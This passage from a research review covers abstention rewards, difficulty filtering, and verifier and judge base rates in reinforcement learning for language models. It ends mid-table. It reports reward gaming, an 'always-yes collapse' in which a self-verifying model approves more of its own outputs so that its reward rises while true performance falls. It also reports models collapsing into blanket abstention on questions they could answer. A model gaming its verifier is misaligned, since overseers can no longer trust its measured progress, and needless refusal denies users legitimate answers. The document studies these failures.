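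### Changing the reward while keeping the prompts

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) varied the reward while keeping the mixture of problems fixed at about 30% unanswerable and 70% answerable. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 worked examples that included abstentions, then trained it with GRPO. On an unanswerable problem, the reward was 0.3 for "I don't know", plus 0.7 if a small language model judged that the answer also identified what was missing. On an answerable problem, the reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know".

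| Version | Abstention, unanswerable | Abstention, answerable | Accuracy, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Fine-tuning only | 51.9% | 17.3% | 55.4% |
| Full method | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| Penalty of 0.5 for needless abstention | 63.9% | 22.8% | 57.1% |
| No such penalty | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| No unanswerable training data | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |

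Removing the penalty for needless abstention raised abstention on both answerable and unanswerable questions and lowered accuracy by 11 points, although the prompts were the same. The expected rewards explain why abstention rose. Take the case of a problem that the model would solve half the time if it were answerable, with full marks for the explanation. Without the penalty, abstaining has at least as high an expected reward as answering when the problem is at least 33% likely to be unanswerable. With the full penalty, that threshold is 60%.

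The last row's evidence about prompt selection has the same confound as the earlier study, in a stronger form. Without unanswerable problems, "I don't know" earned −1 on every prompt, so it was worse than any wrong answer. Liang and colleagues emphasise that their method improved accuracy by 8 points over the original model, but training without unanswerable data improved it by 19, so abstention appears to reduce accuracy more than their comparison suggests.

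### When answering pays

Other rewards encourage abstention by penalising wrong answers, which needs no labels for unanswerable questions. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. If the model is right with probability q, answering earns on average

q − L(1 − q) = (1 + L)q − L

The expected reward for answering is positive when q > L/(1 + L), where q is the probability of being correct and L is the penalty for a wrong answer. Chow derived this rule in 1970 for classifiers that can reject an input. With a penalty of 1, answering is worthwhile only when q is above 50%, and with a penalty of 9, only when it is above 90%. The plain correctness reward sets L to 0, so guessing is never worse than abstaining.

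The rule assumes that the model treats each question separately. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested how closely a trained model follows this rule. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, using GRPO without division by the standard deviation. Before training, the model answered 98% of held-out problems, and 70.1% of its answers to the training problems were correct. At that accuracy, the break-even penalty is 0.701/0.299 = 2.34. They trained for 100 steps with penalties of 0.25, 0.8, 1.25 and 4 times this value.

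| Penalty L | Accuracy at which answering pays | Runs | Held-out problems answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 2 | 97% and 99% |
| 1.88 | 65% | 1 | 97% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 1 | 94% |
| 9.38 | 90% | 2 | 1% or less |

Based on its starting accuracy, the model should have stopped answering in the third row, but it kept answering because its accuracy on the training problems it answered passed 75% within 40 steps. This rise was probably not just the result of skipping hard problems, since accuracy also rose to 79% with the lowest penalty, where the model hardly ever abstained. With the highest penalty, the model reached only 77% and 80% accuracy in the two runs, below the 90% it needed, and gradually stopped answering.

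The model followed the rule much more closely for its average accuracy than for individual problems. At the highest penalty, it abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight samples before training. At the two lowest penalties, it still answered most of the problems whose pass rates were below the threshold. The model was somewhat selective only in the 2.93 run, where it abstained on 11% of the problems it had originally solved in at most five of eight samples and on 1% of the others.

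The 2.93 result comes from a single run, but Bottman and Oblomkov tested the role of improvement more directly on a logic task. The model could claim without proof that a statement followed from given rules, for a guaranteed reward, or argue that it did not follow, for a larger reward if a checker accepted the argument. In a control, a lottery replaced the checker and rewarded these arguments at random at the model's initial success rate, so better arguments earned nothing extra. Slightly below the break-even point, all four runs with the checker returned to giving the honest verdict on most of the underivable statements, while all four with the lottery ended up choosing the guaranteed reward almost every time.

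### How a filter could move the outcome

If average accuracy determines whether a model keeps answering, a filter that changes the average should also be able to change whether the model answers. This is an inference, since no experiment has combined a penalty for wrong answers with different difficulty filters. An example is the earlier pool of 500 easy prompts (pass rate 0.95), 200 medium (0.5) and 300 hard (0.02), with a penalty of 1, which sets the threshold for answering at 50%.

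| Prompts kept | Average accuracy | Average reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| All | 58% | +0.16 |
| Without the easy ones | 21% | −0.58 |
| Without the hard ones | 82% | +0.64 |

Dropping the easy prompts would push the model towards abstaining, perhaps even on easy questions that it would get right, while dropping the hard ones would push it towards answering everything. The plain average is only a rough guide to these effects. Bottman and Oblomkov derive a formula in which a prompt's influence on whether the model answers or abstains is proportional to h(1 − h), where h is the probability that it answers. Easy prompts on which the model never abstains therefore have little influence, and removing them may matter less than the table suggests.

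An online band could have a larger effect, because it keeps replacing problems as the model improves. In Bae and colleagues' experiments, a 0.2–0.8 filter held the share of correct answers near 50% throughout training. With a penalty of 2.93, the model must get about 75% right for answering to be worthwhile. The GSM8K model passed 75% because its problems stayed the same while it improved. If a filter had kept supplying harder problems, the model might have stopped answering despite learning just as much.

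The filter's effect also depends on what it counts. Suppose a group contains no correct answers, six wrong ones and two abstentions. With a penalty of 1 and no division, the abstentions get +0.75 and the wrong answers −0.25, so the group trains the model to abstain. A filter that looks only at correctness discards this group as never solved, but keeps a group of six correct answers and two abstentions, which trains the model to answer. It would therefore remove some of the training signal for abstaining on hard prompts while keeping the signal for answering easy ones. As with confidence rewards, a filter on the variance of the total reward would keep both groups.

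### Collapse into abstention

In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report the closest test of dropping hard prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of high-accuracy and low-accuracy factual questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose reward on average. The model's first token determined whether it would answer or abstain, so they could read off the exact probability of answering. They tracked 500 held-out high-accuracy questions.

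Within ten updates, the median probability of answering these questions fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control, they set the reward advantages of the low-accuracy training questions to zero and left everything else the same, including the KL penalty. The median then stayed at 1.000 in all three runs. The hard questions therefore caused the model to stop answering the easy ones, and filtering out the hard questions would probably have prevented this. The control did not drop easy questions, so the opposite prediction remains untested.

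The collapse is hard to reverse because the model has to answer in order to learn that answering is rewarded. If it answers with probability 0.008, only 6% of groups of eight responses contain an answer. Che and colleagues show that the gradient of the reward with respect to this choice contains the factor h(1 − h), where h is the probability of answering, so the gradient vanishes as h approaches zero. The gradient of the usual KL penalty contains the same factor, so the penalty that should keep the model near its starting point also weakens. Meanwhile, the average training reward rises from a negative value towards zero, so a trainer who watched only that curve would see an improvement. A 7-billion-parameter model did recover, but only after about 6,000 further updates.

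Dynamic sampling does not help, because dropping groups with identical rewards only rescales the reward gradient. Che and colleagues show that it also weakens the KL penalty relative to the number of samples, since the penalty applies once per update and each update now takes more samples.

Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the effect of the penalty when answers are rare. If seven replies are abstentions and one is a wrong answer, the wrong answer gets −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. A lone correct answer gets +2.65, so the confidence threshold for answering is 50% whatever penalty the trainer chose. He, He and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, where they stated a required accuracy in each prompt and set the penalty to match. With the division, the model abstained equally often at every target.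 When they removed it and rescaled the rewards, average abstention rose from about 19% at a target of 0.1 to 49% at a target of 0.9. Accuracy on the answered questions rose from 68% to 81%, still below the 90% target.

Abstention rewards don't always lead to collapse. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. Che and colleagues point out that some reported successes used a penalty of 1 and training data on which average accuracy may have been above the threshold. If the starting model is weak, even a small reward can cause collapse. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a search agent that began reinforcement learning without preliminary training abstained 99.9% of the time when the reward for abstaining was only 0.05. Even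 if wrong answers carry no penalty, such a reward makes abstaining the better choice wherever accuracy is below 5%.

One remedy is to start with a lenient reward and tighten it once accuracy has risen, which worked on Bottman and Oblomkov's logic task. Che and colleagues prefer to have the model answer every question and report its confidence during training, then apply a threshold to that confidence when people use the model. In the version they tested, the share of questions above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80% as calibration improved. Damani and colleagues' model also answered and stated a confidence, even when they had removed the evidence it needed.

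### Whether training removes the ability or only its use

*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) provides good evidence that Qwen3 models that stop abstaining still recognise unanswerable questions and answer them anyway, rather than having lost the ability to recognise them. Li and Gu trained a model on a single arithmetic problem, which asked for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call but omitted the rate for the first minutes. They gave a frozen copy of the model the same problem, preceded by an instruction to answer if possible and otherwise abstain. The model itself was not given the instruction, and ten updates moved its token probabilities towards those of the copy. The training used no answer key and no label marking the problem as unanswerable.

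On 744 test questions in mathematics, history and science, Qwen3-4B's rate of correct abstention rose from 47.0% to 86.1%. It also abstained on 3.2% of the answerable questions, up from none, and its accuracy on them fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. The original model correctly abstained 74.8% of the time when given the instruction at test time. Qwen3-8B improved about as much as Qwen3-4B, while the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained only 11 points.

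Training on the same problem with the missing rate restored did not increase abstention (45.8%). Li and Gu conclude that the missing information drives the effect. This is mostly right, although one of their two other answerable problems raised abstention to 60.9%. The choice of example also matters, since two of the six other unanswerable problems they selected from their training pool had almost no effect.

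To see what had changed inside the model, Li and Gu trained linear probes on the original model's activations to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. The average AUROC was 0.957 before the ten updates and 0.955 afterwards, so the model already had this information before the updates. The model also identified the problem in its written reasoning for nearly four out of five unanswerable questions, but the original model still answered in 42.7% of those cases, compared with 4.5% after the updates.

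Li and Gu blame earlier training that rewarded final answers, but they did not compare checkpoints from before and after that training. Their experiment therefore can't show that reinforcement learning suppressed abstention, let alone that a difficulty filter did. Bottman and Oblomkov made that comparison on their logic task. A probe they fitted before reinforcement learning still separated the two kinds of statement, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, after the model had learned to give the same verdict on both.

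Prompting can also recover some abstention. Adding five worked examples, one of them unanswerable, to the prompt of Abstain-R1's starting model raised its abstention on unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 59.2%. If filtering does make a model abstain less, a short round of training afterwards may therefore restore much of the lost abstention with less sacrifice than giving up the filter.

That hope applies mainly to missing premises, which a model can find by reading the question. The wording of "What is the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 13?" doesn't show that a particular model will get it wrong. Li and Gu found that longer training on their one example gradually made even the larger models abstain on difficult but answerable science questions, where missing knowledge resembles a missing premise.

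## Experiments on verifiers and judges given different shares of correct answers

An evaluator could learn a base rate from its training set or from the examples in its prompt. Researchers have changed the share of correct answers in both places, usually to make training stable. None of the experiments below varies a difficulty filter, but they bear on whether an evaluator accepts more or fewer answers once the mix it receives has changed.

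### How the share enters a verdict

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) set the pattern for trained verifiers. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one by its final answer, and trained a second model to predict the label. Unless the developer balances the labels, the share of correct solutions in such a training set is the solver's average pass rate, so filtering prompts by difficulty changes it. *V-STaR* (2024) trained its verifier on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. This removes the base rate of correct solutions, as in other reward models trained on pairs.

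Many recent verifiers write out a check and then give a verdict, and training rewards them when the verdict is correct. A verifier trained this way does best by accepting any answer that is more likely to be right than wrong. If half of the answers are correct, it should accept when the evidence in the answer favours correctness at all. If 81% are correct, it should accept unless the evidence favours an error by more than 4.26 to 1. A verifier that can't tell right answers from wrong ones does best by always giving the verdict that is more often correct.

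A learned base rate should therefore raise or lower both the share of correct answers that the evaluator accepts (its sensitivity) and the share of wrong answers that it accepts (one minus its specificity). If an evaluator cannot spot errors, the two shares are close. A single accuracy figure for its verdicts does not distinguish a learned base rate from an inability to spot errors.

### Balanced training sets

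Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, used GRPO to train three Qwen2.5 models to judge their own solutions to mathematics problems. Every batch contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. They balanced the batches because a model's solutions are mostly wrong early in training and mostly right later, which would otherwise give the verifier an uneven mix that changed during training.

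Chen and colleagues also dropped every problem on which all the sampled solutions were wrong, because such problems usually exceed the model's ability. Balancing the classes afterwards returns the base rate to 50%, but it does not undo this one-sided difficulty filter, since the remaining wrong solutions all come from problems the model sometimes solves. Balancing can also distort the success rate at a given difficulty. If we applied this filter to the earlier pool of 500 easy, 200 medium and 300 hard prompts, and then deleted correct answers at random until the classes were equal, the medium prompts would have 22% correct answers instead of 50%. Chen and colleagues spread their sample over many problems, which would change that figure.

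After verification training, the share of correct verdicts on solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, rose from 45.6% to 62.3% for the smallest model and from 64.5% to 69.5% for the largest. Training the largest model only to solve problems brought it to 68.8%, so verification training added little. These figures don't show whether the verifiers approved or rejected too often. If 70% of the solutions were correct, a verifier that approved all of them would have done as well as the largest model. Every verification run in the main experiments used balanced data, so they don't measure the effect of balancing.

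Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) come closer to such a comparison in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction*. They fine-tuned Llama models to write a solution, check it and try again if the check failed. One part of the training data paired correct solutions with approvals, and the other paired wrong solutions with a critique and a correct solution. Weighting the two parts about equally gave higher verification accuracy and steadier reinforcement learning afterwards. Equal weighting may have kept the model from favouring one verdict, but it could also have helped by teaching the model more about the rarer kind of example.

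*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) balanced a verifier's training set without an answer key. The model sampled 32 solutions to a problem and treated the most common answer as correct. It then judged up to eight of the solutions that reached this answer, and training used the problem only if the model approved more than half of them. To teach rejection, the method had the model judge a solution with the rarest answer the same number of times.

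Pan and colleagues compared this with an older method of verifying and revising, which they ran on the same kind of majority-vote labels but without balancing. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the older method's verifier ended up rejecting almost all answers, right or wrong, and the model's final-answer accuracy fell from about 45% to nearly zero. They blame the lack of balance, arguing that wrong answers vary more than correct ones and so dominate what the verifier learns. But the older method also used PPO while theirs used GRPO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balancing.

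Their own analysis shows a limit to balancing. GRPO weights a set of verdicts by √(p(1 − p)), as it does a prompt, where p is the verifier's acceptance rate on the set. If the verifier accepts 95% of the supposedly correct answers and 60% of the supposedly wrong ones, the weights are 0.22 and 0.49, so training concentrates on learning to reject. If it accepts every answer, both weights are zero, so training doesn't change the verifier even with equal numbers of each.

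Training on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers did not balance the verifier's errors either. In a run with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the share of wrong answers it rejected rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while it rejected about 5% of correct answers throughout. After training, it therefore still accepted about half of the wrong answers. The base rate of the training set can't explain this bias toward accepting answers. A difference between the wrong answers in training and those the verifier had to catch might explain it, because it learned to reject the rarest answer to each problem, while the errors it had to catch were the most common ones.

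Pan and colleagues also tested their verifiers at natural base rates by having each model judge its own solutions to benchmark problems. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Test | Solutions correct, before | Verdicts right, before | Solutions correct, after | Verdicts right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 50.1% | 54.0% | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| AMC | 25.5% | 30.9% | 47.6% | 70.9% |
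| GPQA (science) | 29.9% | 35.7% | 36.2% | 58.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 5.2% | 12.9% | 14.6% | 58.8% |

Before training, the model's verdicts were right only slightly more often than its solutions were, as would happen if it approved nearly everything. On AIME 2024, the figures imply that it rejected at most 14% of its wrong solutions. After training, it rejected between 52% and 69% of them. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, however, already rejected more than half of its wrong AIME solutions before any such training.

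The trained verifier did much worse on AIME than on MATH500, mostly because a far larger share of the AIME solutions were wrong. Assuming it accepted 95% of correct solutions on both tests, it rejected nearly the same share of wrong ones, 58% on MATH500 and 53% on AIME. On both AIME and GPQA, rejecting every solution would have produced more correct verdicts than the trained verifier did. A verifier that had adjusted to the low share of correct solutions on these tests would have required more evidence before accepting one.

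### Verifiers that drift toward approval

A verifier can also become lenient without any training examples labelled correct. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained Cohere's Command R7B model to follow instructions such as writing exactly three bullet points. A language model turned each prompt into a checklist, a verifier marked each item as passed or failed, and the reward depended on the share of items passed. They measured real progress on IFEval, a test whose constraints a program can check.

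When the model served as its own verifier and training updated both roles at once, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps, while its measured reward rose. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse". The model can raise its reward by writing better responses or by approving more of the responses it already writes, and the update does not distinguish between the two.

The verifier's initial leniency does not explain the fall. With the starting model as a fixed verifier, the score after 200 steps was 73.8%, almost exactly its starting value. A skewed share of correct examples cannot explain the collapse either, since the reward in the unprotected run came from the model's own approvals and not from labels. Pan and colleagues saw the reverse collapse, where the labels rewarded rejection of supposedly wrong answers.

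Dash and colleagues stabilised training by adding labelled examples for the verifier, repeated votes on each item, and a penalty on "yes" votes for responses that had failed part of the checklist. They also trained the verifier on recent responses it had labelled itself, using thresholds that favoured rejection. With eight votes, an item passed with at least six approvals and failed with three or fewer. They left items with four or five approvals out of this training, which is a kind of difficulty filter. The best of these versions reached 77.0% after 100 steps. Separate, larger verifiers had brought the model to 84–85%, but after 500 steps.

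A rising acceptance rate during joint training is therefore hard to interpret. The answers may be improving, or the verifier may be becoming more lenient, through drift or a changed mix of examples. Running the verifier regularly on a fixed set of labelled answers would show whether its standard had changed.

### Examples in a judge's prompt

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) reports the most direct test of a changed share. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, compared a model's answers to questions about short videos with reference answers and gave a yes or no verdict on each. Its prompt contained four worked examples with verdicts. The researchers varied how many of those four verdicts were "yes" and kept the same 200 answers to be judged from each of two datasets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA. Two people labelled every answer, and another language model settled their disagreements.

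People accepted 56.5% of the answers on NExT-QA and 63.5% on MSVD-QA. The table shows the judge's acceptance rates, with the rates for good and bad answers calculated from the reported error counts.

| Dataset | "Yes" examples | All answers | Good answers | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 73% | 38% |
| NExT-QA | 2 of 4, first set | 55.5% | 63% | 46% |
| NExT-QA | 2 of 4, second set | 55.0% | 68% | 38% |
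| NExT-QA | 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 94% | 76% |
| MSVD-QA | 1 of 4 | 64.0% | 76% | 42% |
| MSVD-QA | 2 of 4, first set | 61.5% | 69% | 48% |
| MSVD-QA | 2 of 4, second set | 66.0% | 79% | 44% |
| MSVD-QA | 3 of 4 | 83.0% | 90% | 71% |

With three "yes" examples, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points above the human rate on NExT-QA and 19.5 points above it on MSVD-QA. It accepted more good answers and more bad ones, as an evaluator that assumed a higher base rate of correct answers would. An equal skew toward "no" left its acceptance rate within 1.5 points of the human rate.

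The simplest account, that the judge takes the examples as a base rate, has trouble explaining this asymmetry. Under that account, three "yes" examples would triple the judge's odds of accepting an answer, and one would cut them to a third. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tends to approve answers, so examples skewed toward "no" only offset that tendency. But with balanced examples, its acceptance rate was within 2.5 points of the human rate, and usually below it. The result could also arise if many answers were just below the judge's threshold for acceptance and few were just above it. The probabilities the judge gave to "yes" and "no" would show whether this was the case, but the team did not record them.

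Only one set of examples had three "yes" verdicts, and it also had a different mix of question types. Chance differences between sets seem too small to explain its higher acceptance rate. On the full NExT-QA test, the other four-example sets produced acceptance rates within about four points of each other, while this set was 27 points above the average of three of them. Ahmad and colleagues also tested prompts with a single example, and acceptance rates were 5 to 7 points higher when its verdict was "yes". This is weaker evidence because rates varied by up to 18 points between single examples, and one "yes" example produced a lower rate than one "no" example on NExT-QA.

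This experiment changed the examples in the judge's prompt but not its weights, so the judge would return to its normal behaviour once those examples were replaced. A verifier trained on filtered answers adjusts its weights over thousands of examples, and it can learn what errors look like as well as how common they are. The reward models of Kang and colleagues are closer to that case. Their training examples shifted scores in both directions, at least when the unfamiliar examples were all correct or all wrong.

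The prompt result matters if a developer takes a judge's examples from training batches. If 81% of the answers in a pool are correct, four drawn at random will include at least three correct ones 83% of the time. If a filter has lowered the share to 73%, this will still happen 70% of the time. The developer can avoid this imbalance in either case by deliberately choosing two correct and two wrong answers.

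### Missed errors that look like a learned base rate

Ahmad and colleagues could attribute the higher acceptance rate to the examples because the answers stayed the same. When the answers also change, an evaluator may accept more of them for other reasons. *CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful control because its verifier cannot learn a base rate.

CLUE records how a model's internal activations change between the start and the end of its reasoning. It averages these changes separately over 10,000 correct solutions and 10,000 wrong ones, then accepts a new solution if its change is closer to the average for correct ones. Doubling the number of correct solutions would make their average more precise but would not systematically bias CLUE toward accepting solutions. But a difficulty filter could move either average by changing which solutions go into it.

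Liang and colleagues tested CLUE on solutions to AIME problems by a weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters and a stronger one with 4 billion. For each model, they built the averages from its own solutions. They also asked GPT-4o to judge the final responses without the reasoning. The shares of correct solutions in the table are approximate and follow from the reported accuracies.

| Solutions | Correct | CLUE accepts, correct / wrong | GPT-4o accepts, correct / wrong |
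|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, AIME 2024 | 45% | 73% / 13% | 57% / 40% |
| Stronger model, AIME 2024 | 79% | 90% / 49% | 84% / 37% |
| Weaker model, AIME 2025 | 35% | 83% / 14% | 61% / 42% |
| Stronger model, AIME 2025 | 75% | 81% / 30% | 85% / 66% |

On AIME 2024, CLUE accepted a larger share of the stronger model's solutions, both correct and wrong. A verifier that had learned a higher base rate of correct answers would be expected to show the same pattern, but CLUE had not learned a base rate. The stronger model's wrong solutions may resemble its correct ones more closely. On AIME 2025, CLUE's acceptance rate hardly changed for correct solutions but doubled for wrong ones, which more clearly suggests that it missed errors. A rise in both acceptance rates is therefore weak evidence of a learned base rate unless the answers are the same in both conditions.

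GPT-4o's results are mixed in the same way. On AIME 2025, it accepted about 24 percentage points more of the stronger model's solutions than of the weaker model's, among both correct and wrong ones. On AIME 2024, it accepted many more of the stronger model's correct solutions and slightly fewer of its wrong ones, so it distinguished them better. Liang and colleagues describe the judge as strongly optimistic, but on the weaker model's solutions it rejected correct ones about as often as it accepted wrong ones. When GPT-4o also saw the reasoning, it accepted 46% of the weaker model's correct solutions to AIME 2024 and 52% of the wrong ones, which shows an inability to spot errors that correcting for the base rate could not fix.

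### Correcting the accuracy that a judge reports

A judge's errors also distort the overall accuracy that it reports for a set of answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, start from the two ways in which a judge can say "correct". If θ is the true accuracy, the expected reported accuracy is

reported = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

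Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (reported + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If its estimate of accuracy is 0.60, the corrected value is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50. If the true accuracy is 0.90, its estimate is 0.84, which is too low. The two kinds of error cancel only when the true accuracy is 0.75. A filter that changes the share of correct answers can therefore change whether the same judge overestimates or underestimates accuracy.

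The correction requires people to label some of the judged answers so that the developer can estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If they label 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the 95% interval around 0.50 in this example is about ±0.09, however many more answers the judge scores. Labelling 200 of the test answers directly would give about ±0.07 without a judge. Lee and colleagues show that, for a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, the correction can beat direct labelling only if both exceed about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human preferences between pairs of responses, was good enough.

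The Rogan–Gladen correction stays valid when the base rate changes, as long as the judge accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rates as before. The odds correction for individual scores makes the same assumption of a pure prior shift. An alternative is to measure how often accepted and rejected answers are correct in a labelled set and apply those rates to new answers, but this can give a wrong estimate when the base rate changes. In a labelled set with a base rate of 0.5, about 75% of the answers the example judge accepts are correct, as are 12.5% of those it rejects. On a new set with a true accuracy of 0.80, the judge accepts 78% of answers, so the alternative estimates accuracy as 0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.125 = 0.61, while the Rogan–Gladen formula gives 0.80.

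Difficulty filtering can violate the assumption here too. Suppose a judge rejects 90% of wrong answers to hard prompts, 70% to medium ones and 50% to easy ones. Its specificity is 0.83 in the earlier pool but 0.72 in the groups that dynamic sampling keeps, because a smaller share of their wrong answers comes from hard prompts. If its sensitivity is 0.90 throughout, a developer who used the specificity measured on the kept groups to correct the full pool's accuracy would get 0.51, when the true value is 0.58.

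A judge's error rates also depend on how its task is worded, so rates measured with one prompt can't be assumed to hold for another. When Dash and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B whether a whole response met its instructions, it accepted 48% of good responses and 34% of bad ones. When they asked about one requirement at a time, it accepted 87% of the requirements that the response met and 28% of those it didn't.

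Judges' error rates also differ between the models being judged. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The table shows the difference each method estimated, using two judges.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
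|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | +0.048 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −0.127 | −0.115 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −0.330 | −0.218 |
| Correction with each model's own error rates | −0.002 | −0.066 |
| PPI++ | +0.149 | +0.137 |

The shared correction made the error worse and put its whole 95% interval on the wrong side of zero. Using separate error rates avoided this false certainty, but the intervals were about 1 wide, which made them useless. PPI++, which starts from each model's human-labelled accuracy and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts, got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size.

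The cause is the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which Fiedler calls J. Mistral Large had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Dividing by 0.09 turns a one-point error in the reported accuracy into an 11-point error in the corrected accuracy. Fiedler recommends reporting J for every model and treating a difference in J as a warning against using the same error rates for different models.

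However, a correction can fail on another model's answers even when J is nearly the same, as happened with GPT-4o on AIME 2025. J was 0.19 for the weaker model's solutions and 0.20 for the stronger model's, because GPT-4o accepted a larger share of both the correct and the wrong solutions from the stronger model, and the two increases offset each other. GPT-4o accepted about 80% of the stronger model's solutions overall, and correcting that figure with the error rates from the weaker model gives an impossible accuracy of about 2. To reuse a correction from filtered answers on unfiltered ones, or from one checkpoint on the next, a developer therefore has to compare sensitivity and specificity separately, on labelled answers from both.

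## Observations of released models

Several released reasoning models abstain less often than the models they were trained from, though some state their confidence more accurately. Difficulty filters may have contributed to either change, but comparing released models can't isolate the filters' effect, because developers rarely disclose their filters and no released model has a counterpart that differs only in being trained without one.

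### Abstention before and after reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some rest on a false premise, some concern matters of opinion or recent events, and some lack a necessary fact. The team made unanswerable versions of mathematics and science problems by deleting all the text before the final question. A small language model judged whether each response was an abstention, which could be an admission of ignorance, an expression of uncertainty or a remark about what was missing. Its judgments matched human labels for 88% of a sample of responses. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

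Kirichenko and colleagues report that fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) points out that this average covers only two pairs of models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and s1.1-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In both pairs, the reasoning model learned by imitating written reasoning, not by reinforcement learning on its own answers. The 24% figure is therefore evidence about imitation, although the DeepSeek model's examples came from a model that had gone through reinforcement learning.

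The evidence on RLVR comes from the Tülu 3 models, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and then preference training raised abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question. RLVR on mathematics and checkable instructions then lowered it. This last stage used PPO, which doesn't need groups of answers, so the drop probably happened without dynamic sampling. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that optimising for a clear-cut correctness reward makes models worse at handling uncertain questions.

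Ravikumar similarly argues that a reward that never gives credit for declining to answer selects against declining throughout training. The paper cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on GSM8K made models more likely to call unavailable tools, even though the training problems involved no tools. Neither account depends on filtering prompts by difficulty.

Tülu's abstention on questions that lacked necessary context also fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. This may be because the training data contained few such questions, as Kirichenko and colleagues suggest. A filter that drops prompts the model never solves could cause the same shortage, but the developer might also never have collected such questions.

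### Abstention in models from 2026

Newer models differ so much in how often they abstain that reasoning training alone can't determine the rate. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research. Each question had four possible answers and the option "I abstain from answering." In a second version, a wrong answer replaced the correct one, so abstaining was the only right choice. The table shows five of the models. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from the reported rates.

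| Model | Abstains, answer present | Abstains, answer removed | Accuracy when it answers, answer present |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 59% |
| Astra (OpenAI) | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |

Sol and Astra come from the same developer, but their abstention rates are 63 points apart. Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first version as false, because a correct option was available. This seems harsh for Astra, which answered only 37% of the time but was right in about 92% of those cases. It may have abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong.

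Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only five points on average, and the increase was statistically significant only for Claude Fable 5.1 and Astra. Even Astra chose a wrong option 26% of the time when the right one was absent, compared with about 3% when it was present. It could pick out the correct answer but often could not reject the remaining four, perhaps because models treat a list of options as a sign that one of them is right. No expert reviewed the machine-written questions, so some of the intended answers may be wrong.

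### Better stated confidence in reasoning models

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary instruction-tuned models with reasoning models of the same size. Some of the reasoning models were trained only to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and others also had reinforcement learning. Each model was asked to reason, answer and state its confidence. The table gives the results for the 32-billion-parameter models. AIME covers the 2024 and 2025 competitions, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and SimpleQA and FreshQA contain questions with short factual answers.

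| | Qwen2.5 Instruct | R1-Distill (imitation) | Skywork-OR1 (imitation, then RL) |
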